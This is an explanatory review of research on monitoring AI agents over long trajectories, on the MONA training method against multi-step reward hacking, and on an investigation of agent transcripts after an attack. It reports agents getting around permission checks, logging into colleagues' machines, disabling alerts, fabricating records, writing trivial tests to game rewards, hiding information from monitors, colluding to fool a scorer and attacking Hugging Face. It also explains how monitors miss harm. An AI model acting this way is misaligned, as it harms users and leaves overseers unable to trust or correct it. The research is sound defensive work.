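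Claude Code has a milder version of this rule in its auto mode, where a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software stops the agent and turns to a human after three consecutive refusals or 20 in a session. This is a very simple form of trajectory-level oversight, since repeated refusals justify stopping the agent even though a single one wouldn't.

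People who approve actions one at a time have a different problem, which is that they miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

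This is more direct evidence of declining attention than Mitchell and colleagues had, though only within a session. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the study compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late, and these groups may have differed in other ways. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but the difference suggests that people engage more when they can see what a group of actions is for.

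Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action, judges each action in light of the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. If the agent writes a program to a file and later runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the program does. The classifier also checks tasks when one agent hands them to another, because the second agent receives the instruction as though it came from the user.

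In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Giving a classifier the history therefore doesn't guarantee a better verdict, since earlier steps can make a dangerous action look authorised.

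OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

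### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It doesn't give the number of actions, so we can't calculate a catch rate to compare with other monitors. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

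OpenAI notes that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The company had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test provides little evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour.

The misses included an agent that opened a second session of a coding tool with its permission checks turned off, although it could have done the job with them on. Another agent noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It logged in to some under its user's name and tried but failed to get into others belonging to colleagues. A third agent, whose commands were hanging, issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

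The low ratings may partly reflect luck, because two of these agents would have done more if their commands had worked. Rating what the agent attempted would be more useful for judging a monitor than rating what happened.

OpenAI chose the tasks and reported the results itself, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Mowshowitz adds that the test shows the safeguards catching attempts but doesn't show the model making fewer of them. He also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system caught the incident only afterwards. The company restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to detect.

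Outside assessors may provide independent evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

OpenAI has meanwhile expanded the monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how this works for internal use of Codex. At the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space, a model reviews only the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this model flags something, an investigating agent can read all the available transcripts and reconstruct the sequence of events.

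This saves computing power, but the full sequence gets a close reading only after a recent part of it has looked suspicious. If the harm is spread thinly enough, the investigating agent may never receive the case. Even with selective review, the monitoring requires extra computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* put the extra computing for an earlier version at about 20% of that used by the work it covered. By November, the monitoring covered every internal deployment that used tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

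OpenAI also replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face attack, and the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after they first left their sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a news report in Spanish, notes that this was again the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation had been published. Leaving a sandbox is conspicuous, so the result doesn't show how well the system detects harm spread over many ordinary-looking steps.

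### Why pooling evidence should help

In principle, a monitor can detect harm across a whole run even when no single step is suspicious, because weak evidence from many steps adds up. Suppose a monitor gives each step a suspicion score. The scores average 0 in harmless runs, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1, and 0.2 in harmful runs. On a single step, this difference is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

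Now suppose the monitor adds up the scores over n steps. The expected total for a harmful run is 0.2n, but random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n. The distance between harmful and harmless runs, in standard deviations, is therefore

separation = 0.2n / √n = 0.2√n

For 400 steps, the expected total is 80 and the standard deviation is 20, which gives a separation of 4. The table shows how many harmful runs the monitor would catch if its threshold flagged 1% of harmless ones and the totals followed a bell curve. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two steps.

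| Steps | Separation, independent errors | Harmful runs caught | Separation, correlated errors | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 37% | 1.4 | 18% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 95% | 1.8 | 30% |

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the catch rate over 400 steps from 95% to 30%, and the separation then never exceeds 2, however long the run. Correlated errors are likely in practice, because an unusual but legitimate task can make every step look odd, and a monitor that misunderstands the task early may misread everything that follows.

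The score must also be unbiased. If the monitor rates harmless steps 0.05 too high on average, a harmless run of 400 steps scores one standard deviation too high, and its chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to 9%. Over 1,600 steps, the chance rises to 37%. A constant bias matters more as a run gets longer, even though random errors matter less.

The calculation also assumes that the kind of harm is known in advance, and so which details should raise the score. Suppose the monitor instead has to check for 1,000 kinds of harm, with a separate score for each. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 1% then requires a much higher threshold for each score, and at a separation of 4 the monitor catches only about 40% of harmful runs.

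Even a monitor that scores each step accurately can miss harm that depends on how the steps relate to each other. Suppose a company forbids paying any supplier more than $5,000 in one day, and an agent pays the same supplier $3,100 three times that day. If each payment looks ordinary, each gets a suspicion score of 0, and the scores add up to 0. To catch the violation, the monitor has to add up the payments. This example supports the critics of Shlegeris, because a reviewer could study any one payment at length and find nothing wrong. But it also supports his view that the problem is mainly one of cost, since keeping a running total for each supplier would be cheap.

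Pooling also takes time. In the example with independent errors, the monitor catches only 37% of harmful runs by step 100, when a quarter of the damage may already be done. Whole-trajectory monitoring therefore can't replace approval for irreversible actions.

### Longer transcripts and worse monitors

Real monitors usually read a transcript and give one overall verdict rather than adding up independent scores, and a longer transcript can make that verdict worse. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, tested this by lengthening transcripts of a task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The monitors saw the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its reasoning, and gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

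The original transcripts were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers added unrelated email and file searches to extend some past 50,000. They also created four kinds of violation by the agent: paying an address that differed slightly from the right one, paying the wrong person for a given role, splitting a prohibited payment into smaller ones, and using money from a category the user had ruled out. Each malicious trajectory had a counterpart without the violation.

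Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = average score of malicious trajectories − average score of benign trajectories

If malicious trajectories have an average suspicion score of 3.5 and benign ones 2.0, the gap is 1.5. A monitor that gives every trajectory a 4 has a gap of 0, even though its scores for malicious trajectories are high.

Yang and colleagues report that standard monitors rated benign trajectories as more suspicious than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. These monitors read the whole transcript and checked for anything a user might find concerning. In the more detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two kinds of trajectory shrinks to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens, so it may be more accurate to say that the monitor stopped distinguishing between them. If it no longer detected the violation, the benign trajectory would often score higher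 by chance. The monitor's performance fell most sharply on the slightly wrong address and the split payment. It did poorly on the other two violations at every length.

Length may not be the only cause, because the added material also changed what the agent appeared to be doing. For the wrong-address violation, inserted events made up 10% of the tokens in transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 47% in the next length group. For the wrong-person violation, the share rose from 2% to 47%. An agent that spends half its time on searches unrelated to the payments may deserve some suspicion. The split-payment transcripts, the only ones in which the harm was spread over several actions, had 6% to 10% inserted material at every length, so most of their added length must have come from something else. A cleaner test would lengthen transcripts with more of the same kind of work.

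To address this, Yang and colleagues split the job between two models. The first reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, a short structured list of the facts relevant to a particular violation, such as every payment in a repeated series. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. This resembles the extract-and-evaluate method in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*.

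With the ledger, the gap for Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 for most violations beyond 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models tested got better at detecting payments from a forbidden category. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex violations, which suggests that a ledger can't fully make up for a weak monitor.

The ledger also reduced refusals. As a standard monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the split-payment transcripts up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it treated the request to judge suspicious payments as a request to help launder money. The ledger's neutral instructions avoided these refusals, but sometimes made the payments look so routine that the second model gave them a low score.

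The ledger had an important advantage in this comparison, because the ledger model got separate instructions for each violation, while the standard monitor had to look for any concerning behaviour. For the forbidden category, the ledger model had to quote the user's restriction, check whether the agent had respected it and write "pass" or "fail". The second model had instructions to give a pass the lowest suspicion score and a clear fail a high one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the more specific instructions. Giving the standard monitor the same specific question would show how much the ledger itself contributes.

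Developers could keep a separate ledger for each known kind of harm. But if each of 20 ledgers independently raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs, together they would flag about 18% of those runs, a serious burden when there are many transcripts to review. Developers would still need a general monitor for harms nobody had thought of.

Long transcripts can also make monitors miss more harm. *Classifier context rot* reports that three frontier models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, though it didn't test harm spread over the whole transcript.

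### Accident, overzealousness or sabotage

An agent can accidentally cause harm that builds up over many steps if it misunderstands its situation. For example, an early mistake can spread through the rest of a run. An overzealous agent can also cause harm when it understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user has allowed in order to reach it. Sabotage is deliberate damage disguised as ordinary work.

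OpenAI's long-running model was overzealous. It knowingly got around a restriction, but it was trying to complete its task and told the user what it was doing. The 52 actions in Anthropic's test were overzealous too. Anthropic says such cases are hard to catch because the reasoning isn't hostile and the action resembles sensible problem-solving. When it described auto mode, Anthropic had seen honest mistakes but had not seen models pursue goals of their own in practice. Anthropic also guards against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent, which may then do deliberate harm on an outsider's behalf.

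A transcript doesn't always show whether an agent made a mistake or intended harm. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled security alerts, apparently because it misread the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. A reviewer who saw only that the agent had disabled the alerts would have good reason to suspect sabotage. Seeing the instruction would give the reviewer an innocent explanation, though a deceptive agent could use it as an excuse.

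Yang and colleagues inserted the violations in the trajectories they call malicious, so their results show whether monitors notice a violation, not whether an agent would choose to commit one. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, the harmful intent belongs to the user, who divides a harmful request into subtasks that each seem benign. Across 50 tasks involving harms such as fraud and harassment, monitors distinguished malicious from benign intent with up to 86% accuracy. They did significantly better when they could judge the original request directly. This is good evidence that dividing up a harmful goal makes it harder to recognise, but the study tested users misusing an agent rather than an agent committing sabotage.

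The evidence for intended sabotage is more limited. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. They found covert actions in controlled tests of models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI had no evidence at the time that deployed models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways. Covert actions are an imperfect sign of a secret agenda, because a model may hide a failure just to appear successful.

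OpenAI's later audits, which use other agents to provoke misbehaviour, found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. This is more worrying than openly getting around a check, because the user doesn't learn that the original data is gone. But the models may still have been trying to finish the task.

Anthropic blocks a dangerous action whatever its cause, because the immediate damage would be the same. The cause matters more in deciding what to do next. If an agent misread an instruction, its developer can clarify the instruction and check where else the agent might have made the same mistake. If the agent was hiding sabotage, reviewers can no longer rely on its explanations and have to re-examine its earlier work, including runs that no monitor flagged.

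## Training an agent on step approval or on final reward

A monitor can catch an agent whose harmless-looking steps add up to something nobody would approve, but the agent may have learned to act that way in training. When developers reward an agent for the outcome of a task, they can reinforce an early step whose only use is to make a later score easier to get.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as earning a high total reward through an undesired strategy, where at least two of the agent's steps were necessary for that reward but not enough on their own. They proposed a training method that removes the incentive for such hacks even if nobody notices them. They named it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), meaning short-sighted training with far-sighted feedback.

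### Which rewards count towards which steps

Reinforcement learning has to settle how much credit each step deserves for rewards that arrive later, a problem known as credit assignment. Ordinary training credits a step with everything that follows it. At step i of a run with T steps, it favours the action that maximises

r(i) + expected value of [r(i+1) + r(i+2) + … + r(T)]

where r(i) is the reward for step i. Developers often give later rewards less weight. The terms in brackets are what teach an agent to plan. A coding agent learns to read a file before editing it, although reading earns nothing, because runs that include the reading end better. But the same sum also credits a step that makes the final evaluation easier to pass.

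MONA drops the terms in brackets and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

immediate reward(i) + approval(i)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer can discourage a hack without recognising it, as long as they rate its first step lower than an ordinary step, perhaps just because that step looks odd.

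Developers can cut each finished run into one-step episodes before updating the model, so that the update for each step depends only on that step's reward.

### Tests that make the code easy

The main example is a programming task with two steps. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Another copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a penalty for length. This setup imitates a developer who cannot check the work independently and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues kept a separate set of good tests to measure whether the programs worked.

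The tests' rating counts for a tenth as much as the program's score, and each character of code subtracts 0.002 from the total. The table applies these weights to invented scores. In the first row, the agent writes thorough tests and a 200-character program that passes eight of them. In the second, it writes trivial tests, which the rater scores slightly lower, and a 100-character program that passes them all.

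| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same ratings. Ordinary training compares the sums, so it favours trivial tests. Even if the rater gave trivial tests zero, their sum would be 0.80, against 0.50 for thorough tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the rewards for the tests, so it favours thorough ones.

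The agents behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. After 300 to 400 updates, both were writing better code, but the agent from ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. By about 500 updates, the agent from ordinary training was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on the separate tests.

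The experiment shows that the hack can arise but doesn't measure how often it would. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the agent tried.

Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, raised a more basic objection. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater who checked only correctness would score it as highly as a thorough test, and nothing in MONA would discourage it. Lindner agreed that the rater probably had some preference for broader tests, despite its instructions, and said the team hadn't tried a rater without one. He expects that even if the scores were tied, the agent would have no incentive to move towards trivial tests and would mostly keep its original behaviour. MONA's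 success here therefore depends partly on a rater with roughly sensible preferences. Lindner thinks this is a fair model of a human, who might not know which tests are missing but would find ten identical ones strange.

### A hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application, then reads only that summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the "right" decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

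The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although the monitor penalised almost nothing under either method. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had been conveying the applicant's nationality through its tone. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that the same figures left an otherwise identical English applicant very little to spare.

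Farquhar and colleagues present this as an agent learning to evade a monitor, and warn against using monitors as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. The final reward explains why the agent used nationality, but the monitor's penalty probably doesn't explain why the agent hid it. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

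The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which a simple non-language agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a point, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The intended result is one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's released data to report 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour with ordinary training, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as steer an agent away from discovering it.

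These results are close to a best case because the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already behaved as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan over more steps to do well, but the researchers could still find a planning length that avoided hacking. Real overseers also make systematic errors. An overseer who accepted unsafe actions as correct steps, as Rahman and colleagues' annotators often did, would approve those actions every time.

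### Why single answers can't show this failure

If a run has only one step, the brackets in the ordinary objective are empty because there is no later reward for the agent to set up. A study of single answers therefore can't produce multi-step reward hacking, however capable the model or careless the rater. Lindner describes standard training on human ratings as "kind of MONA already" because it usually optimises one response at a time.

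The two kinds of failure also call for different checks. Wen and colleagues' raters approved wrong answers, and a specialist could have found the mistakes in the answers themselves. In the sorting example, the tests are correct and the program passes them, so a rater who judged each output by its stated standard would be right to approve both. A reviewer would find the problem only by asking why the agent chose those tests or by trying the program on an unsorted list.

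Agents trained on longer tasks can still show the same failures as those trained on single answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on whole simulated conversations, using the average score of its replies as the reward. Performance on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as had happened in training on single replies. The model also exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model, such as higher scores for replies that stacked several questions together, so training on whole conversations did not fix them.

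Process supervision, an older idea, also rewards individual steps. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues developed it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It suits mathematics because a reader can check whether a line follows from the lines before it without predicting how the solution will end. A valid early line also can't make a later mistake valid, whereas an agent that writes tests early on can cause a faulty program to be counted as correct later.

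Step rewards alone don't prevent multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent in the ordinary way with the same step rewards as MONA, and it still learned to hack because it optimised their sum. Such an agent learns a process that both looks good and brings a high final score. Lindner says that some researchers originally used "process supervision" to mean what he now calls MONA, but that the term now means feedback on each step without the short-sighted training. A developer who reports using process supervision may therefore have done nothing to prevent multi-step hacking.

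### Approval must not depend on the result

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval on the loan task by basing it on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. Short-sighted training did not prevent this because the approval now depended on the outcome.

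The overseer should therefore judge whether a step seems good without observing its consequences. This rules out several easy ways to generate feedback automatically, and it means that a more accurate forecast isn't always safer. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would score, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, without mentioning that the agent would earn it improperly.

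Filan points out that the dangerous overseer is one who foresees a step's good result but not the bad route to it. An overseer who doesn't see that the step leads to a high score won't reward it for that reason, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. His example is an agent that delegates work to another program or a company, where the overseer knows what the delegate will aim for but not how it will get there. Lindner thinks such cases are less likely than the other two, though he has no general method for designing approval that avoids them.

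### Good plans the overseer can't foresee

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first, but they later considered it brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would probably not have learned it.

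Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it, and he says people can often understand a program's surprising moves after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would test the main assumption behind MONA's usefulness, that people recognise good plans more easily than they devise them. Lindner makes the same point about research, where he often sees that a student's proposal is excellent but wouldn't have thought of it himself.

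In theory, the right kind of approval guarantees a minimum level of performance. Suppose the approval for an action is the total future reward an expert would collect if they took over afterwards. The agent then chooses the best action at each step, assuming the expert will finish the task. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, an agent that does this perfectly collects at least as much reward as the expert, so it would be optimal if the expert were. But the guarantee covers only the measured reward, and it requires accurate estimates of what the expert would achieve.

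The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems. They prefer to improve monitoring and fix hacks as they appear. They expect MONA to matter when people can no longer tell which of an agent's unfamiliar strategies are bad.

### What counts as one step

MONA does not protect against hacking within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote thorough tests and then a program that just listed the expected answer to each one. This was more common with ordinary training, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage it. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

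The protection therefore depends on where developers draw the boundaries between steps. If they treated writing the tests and the program as one step with one combined reward, MONA would again favour the trivial tests in the table, because the same hack would fall within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner adds that the step should be too short for the model to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't reverse. In his example, the overseer judges an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging the result after a day. An hour of work can contain many tool calls, so the overseer would face the same difficulties as any reviewer of a long transcript. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more judgements. Lindner expects the approval to cost more than the simpler training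 saves.

Developers can also let an agent optimise over the next few steps and use approval to account for everything after them. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance, but eventually the agent learned to block the camera again. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the agent could optimise over a longer horizon before it learned to hack. Developers usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack needs, so they have to make a cautious guess at a safe horizon. Even one-step training can't rule out hacking, since an agent might take the first step of a hack for some other reason and exploit it later.

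### Follow-up work and longer tasks

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the difference between their predictions was the reward. The best version never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiments were small pilots, mostly run once, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. The second classifier also needs examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks nobody has identified.

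Other recent work shows why developers want feedback before the end of a task. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) rewarded an agent that navigates screens mainly for the last turn. The agent's runs became much shorter as its reward rose, because it had found a shortcut involving the "complete" action instead of learning which buttons to click. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long answers using search tools. The model searched too little when only the final verdict earned a reward, and too much when tool use earned rewards regardless of the verdict. *OpenReward* solved this by rewarding tool use only when the verdict was correct. That works when developers know the correct verdict, but it makes the reward for a step depend on the outcome, which MONA forbids.

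Research on credit assignment often tries to attribute later rewards to earlier steps more precisely. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does this across an agent's turns, then divides the credit among the words within each turn. Such methods should help agents learn long tasks, but they keep the incentive that MONA removes. If writing trivial tests leads to a higher total reward, an agent will learn that behavior faster with more accurate credit assignment.

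In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that finer credit assignment didn't solve the problem in their experiments either. They put language models in grid puzzles lasting up to 50 steps, each with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between the two. They attribute this to a failure to explore, in which a model settles on a strategy that earns immediate reward before it finds a safer one.

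In one example, GPT-5-mini, which had no extra training on the puzzles, was supposed to circle a track but stepped back and forth over one rewarded square. This earned an average of 9.4 points, while another model that completed laps earned 24.1. Stepping back and forth was therefore a poor strategy even by the visible reward, and it came from too little foresight rather than too much. MONA would correct it only if the overseer's approval for moving on outweighed the immediate reward for going back.

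None of these studies tests MONA on a language-model agent over a long, realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model environments had two steps. They also built an environment with much longer episodes, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but ordinary training never converged on the collusion they expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because agents at the time explored too poorly to train. He expected this to be much easier with newer models, and suggested starting with a task for which developers want the best possible agent, then comparing ways of providing approval.

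## Investigating 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

MONA is meant to stop agents from learning harmful strategies. When agents act harmfully anyway, someone has to work out from the records what they did and why. Three outside researchers tried to do this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

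In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

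### How three people reviewed the records

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. They also had a copy of the message board, whose approximately 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

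The main procedure had three stages:

1. A model read every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An AI analyst, often in charge of many sub-agents, read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.
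3. The researchers checked some of these conclusions by hand.

They ran 12 of these sweeps over the full collection. One of them produced the figure of 700 attackers.

To estimate how much of the board's activity their transcripts missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analyst search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and identified the likely agent for another six. The researchers conclude that agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first claim, because with one miss in 100, the true share could be slightly below 95%.

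An earlier version of this check had shown that the researchers were missing most of the attack activity. During the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the attack activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple text search for the message board, including some from the first set.

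The check worked because the board was a second record of the same events. With only the 285 transcripts, the researchers would have had no comparable way to estimate how much was missing.

### Ninety-eight years of reading

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, they would total 3.9 billion tokens. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours to read them, or about 98 working years of 2,000 hours each. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would read 3.6 million tokens, a little more than one transcript.

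Models remove most of this delay. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to read the whole assumed collection in about ten minutes. But the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take one person more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. The pages were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers didn't have time to read much of the analysis from two sweeps, one on the agents' large joint projects and one on how they organised their teams.

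Checking this work was also slow, because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

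Results also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Using a strict definition, they found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

The analysts were most trustworthy where the researchers could test them against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so an analyst wrote a program to estimate the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The researchers then hid known times and compared them with the estimates. Over about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The researchers couldn't check the analysts' explanations of why an agent joined the attack in the same way.

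Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### False alarms among 30,000 runs

The researchers knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, whereas a monitor of everyday work has to look for bad runs that may not exist. Suppose a company has 30,000 runs, three of them bad, and a monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 2.4 bad runs and about 1,500 harmless ones, so about one flag in 600 will be correct. Even at half an hour per flag, checking them all would take staff about 750 hours.

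The table compares this with an incident involving 700 runs, about the number that attacked Hugging Face, and with a monitor that raises far fewer false alarms.

| Bad runs out of 30,000 | False alarm rate | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2.4 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.4 | 30 | 7% |
| 700 | 5% | 560 | 1,465 | 28% |
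| 700 | 0.1% | 560 | 29 | 95% |

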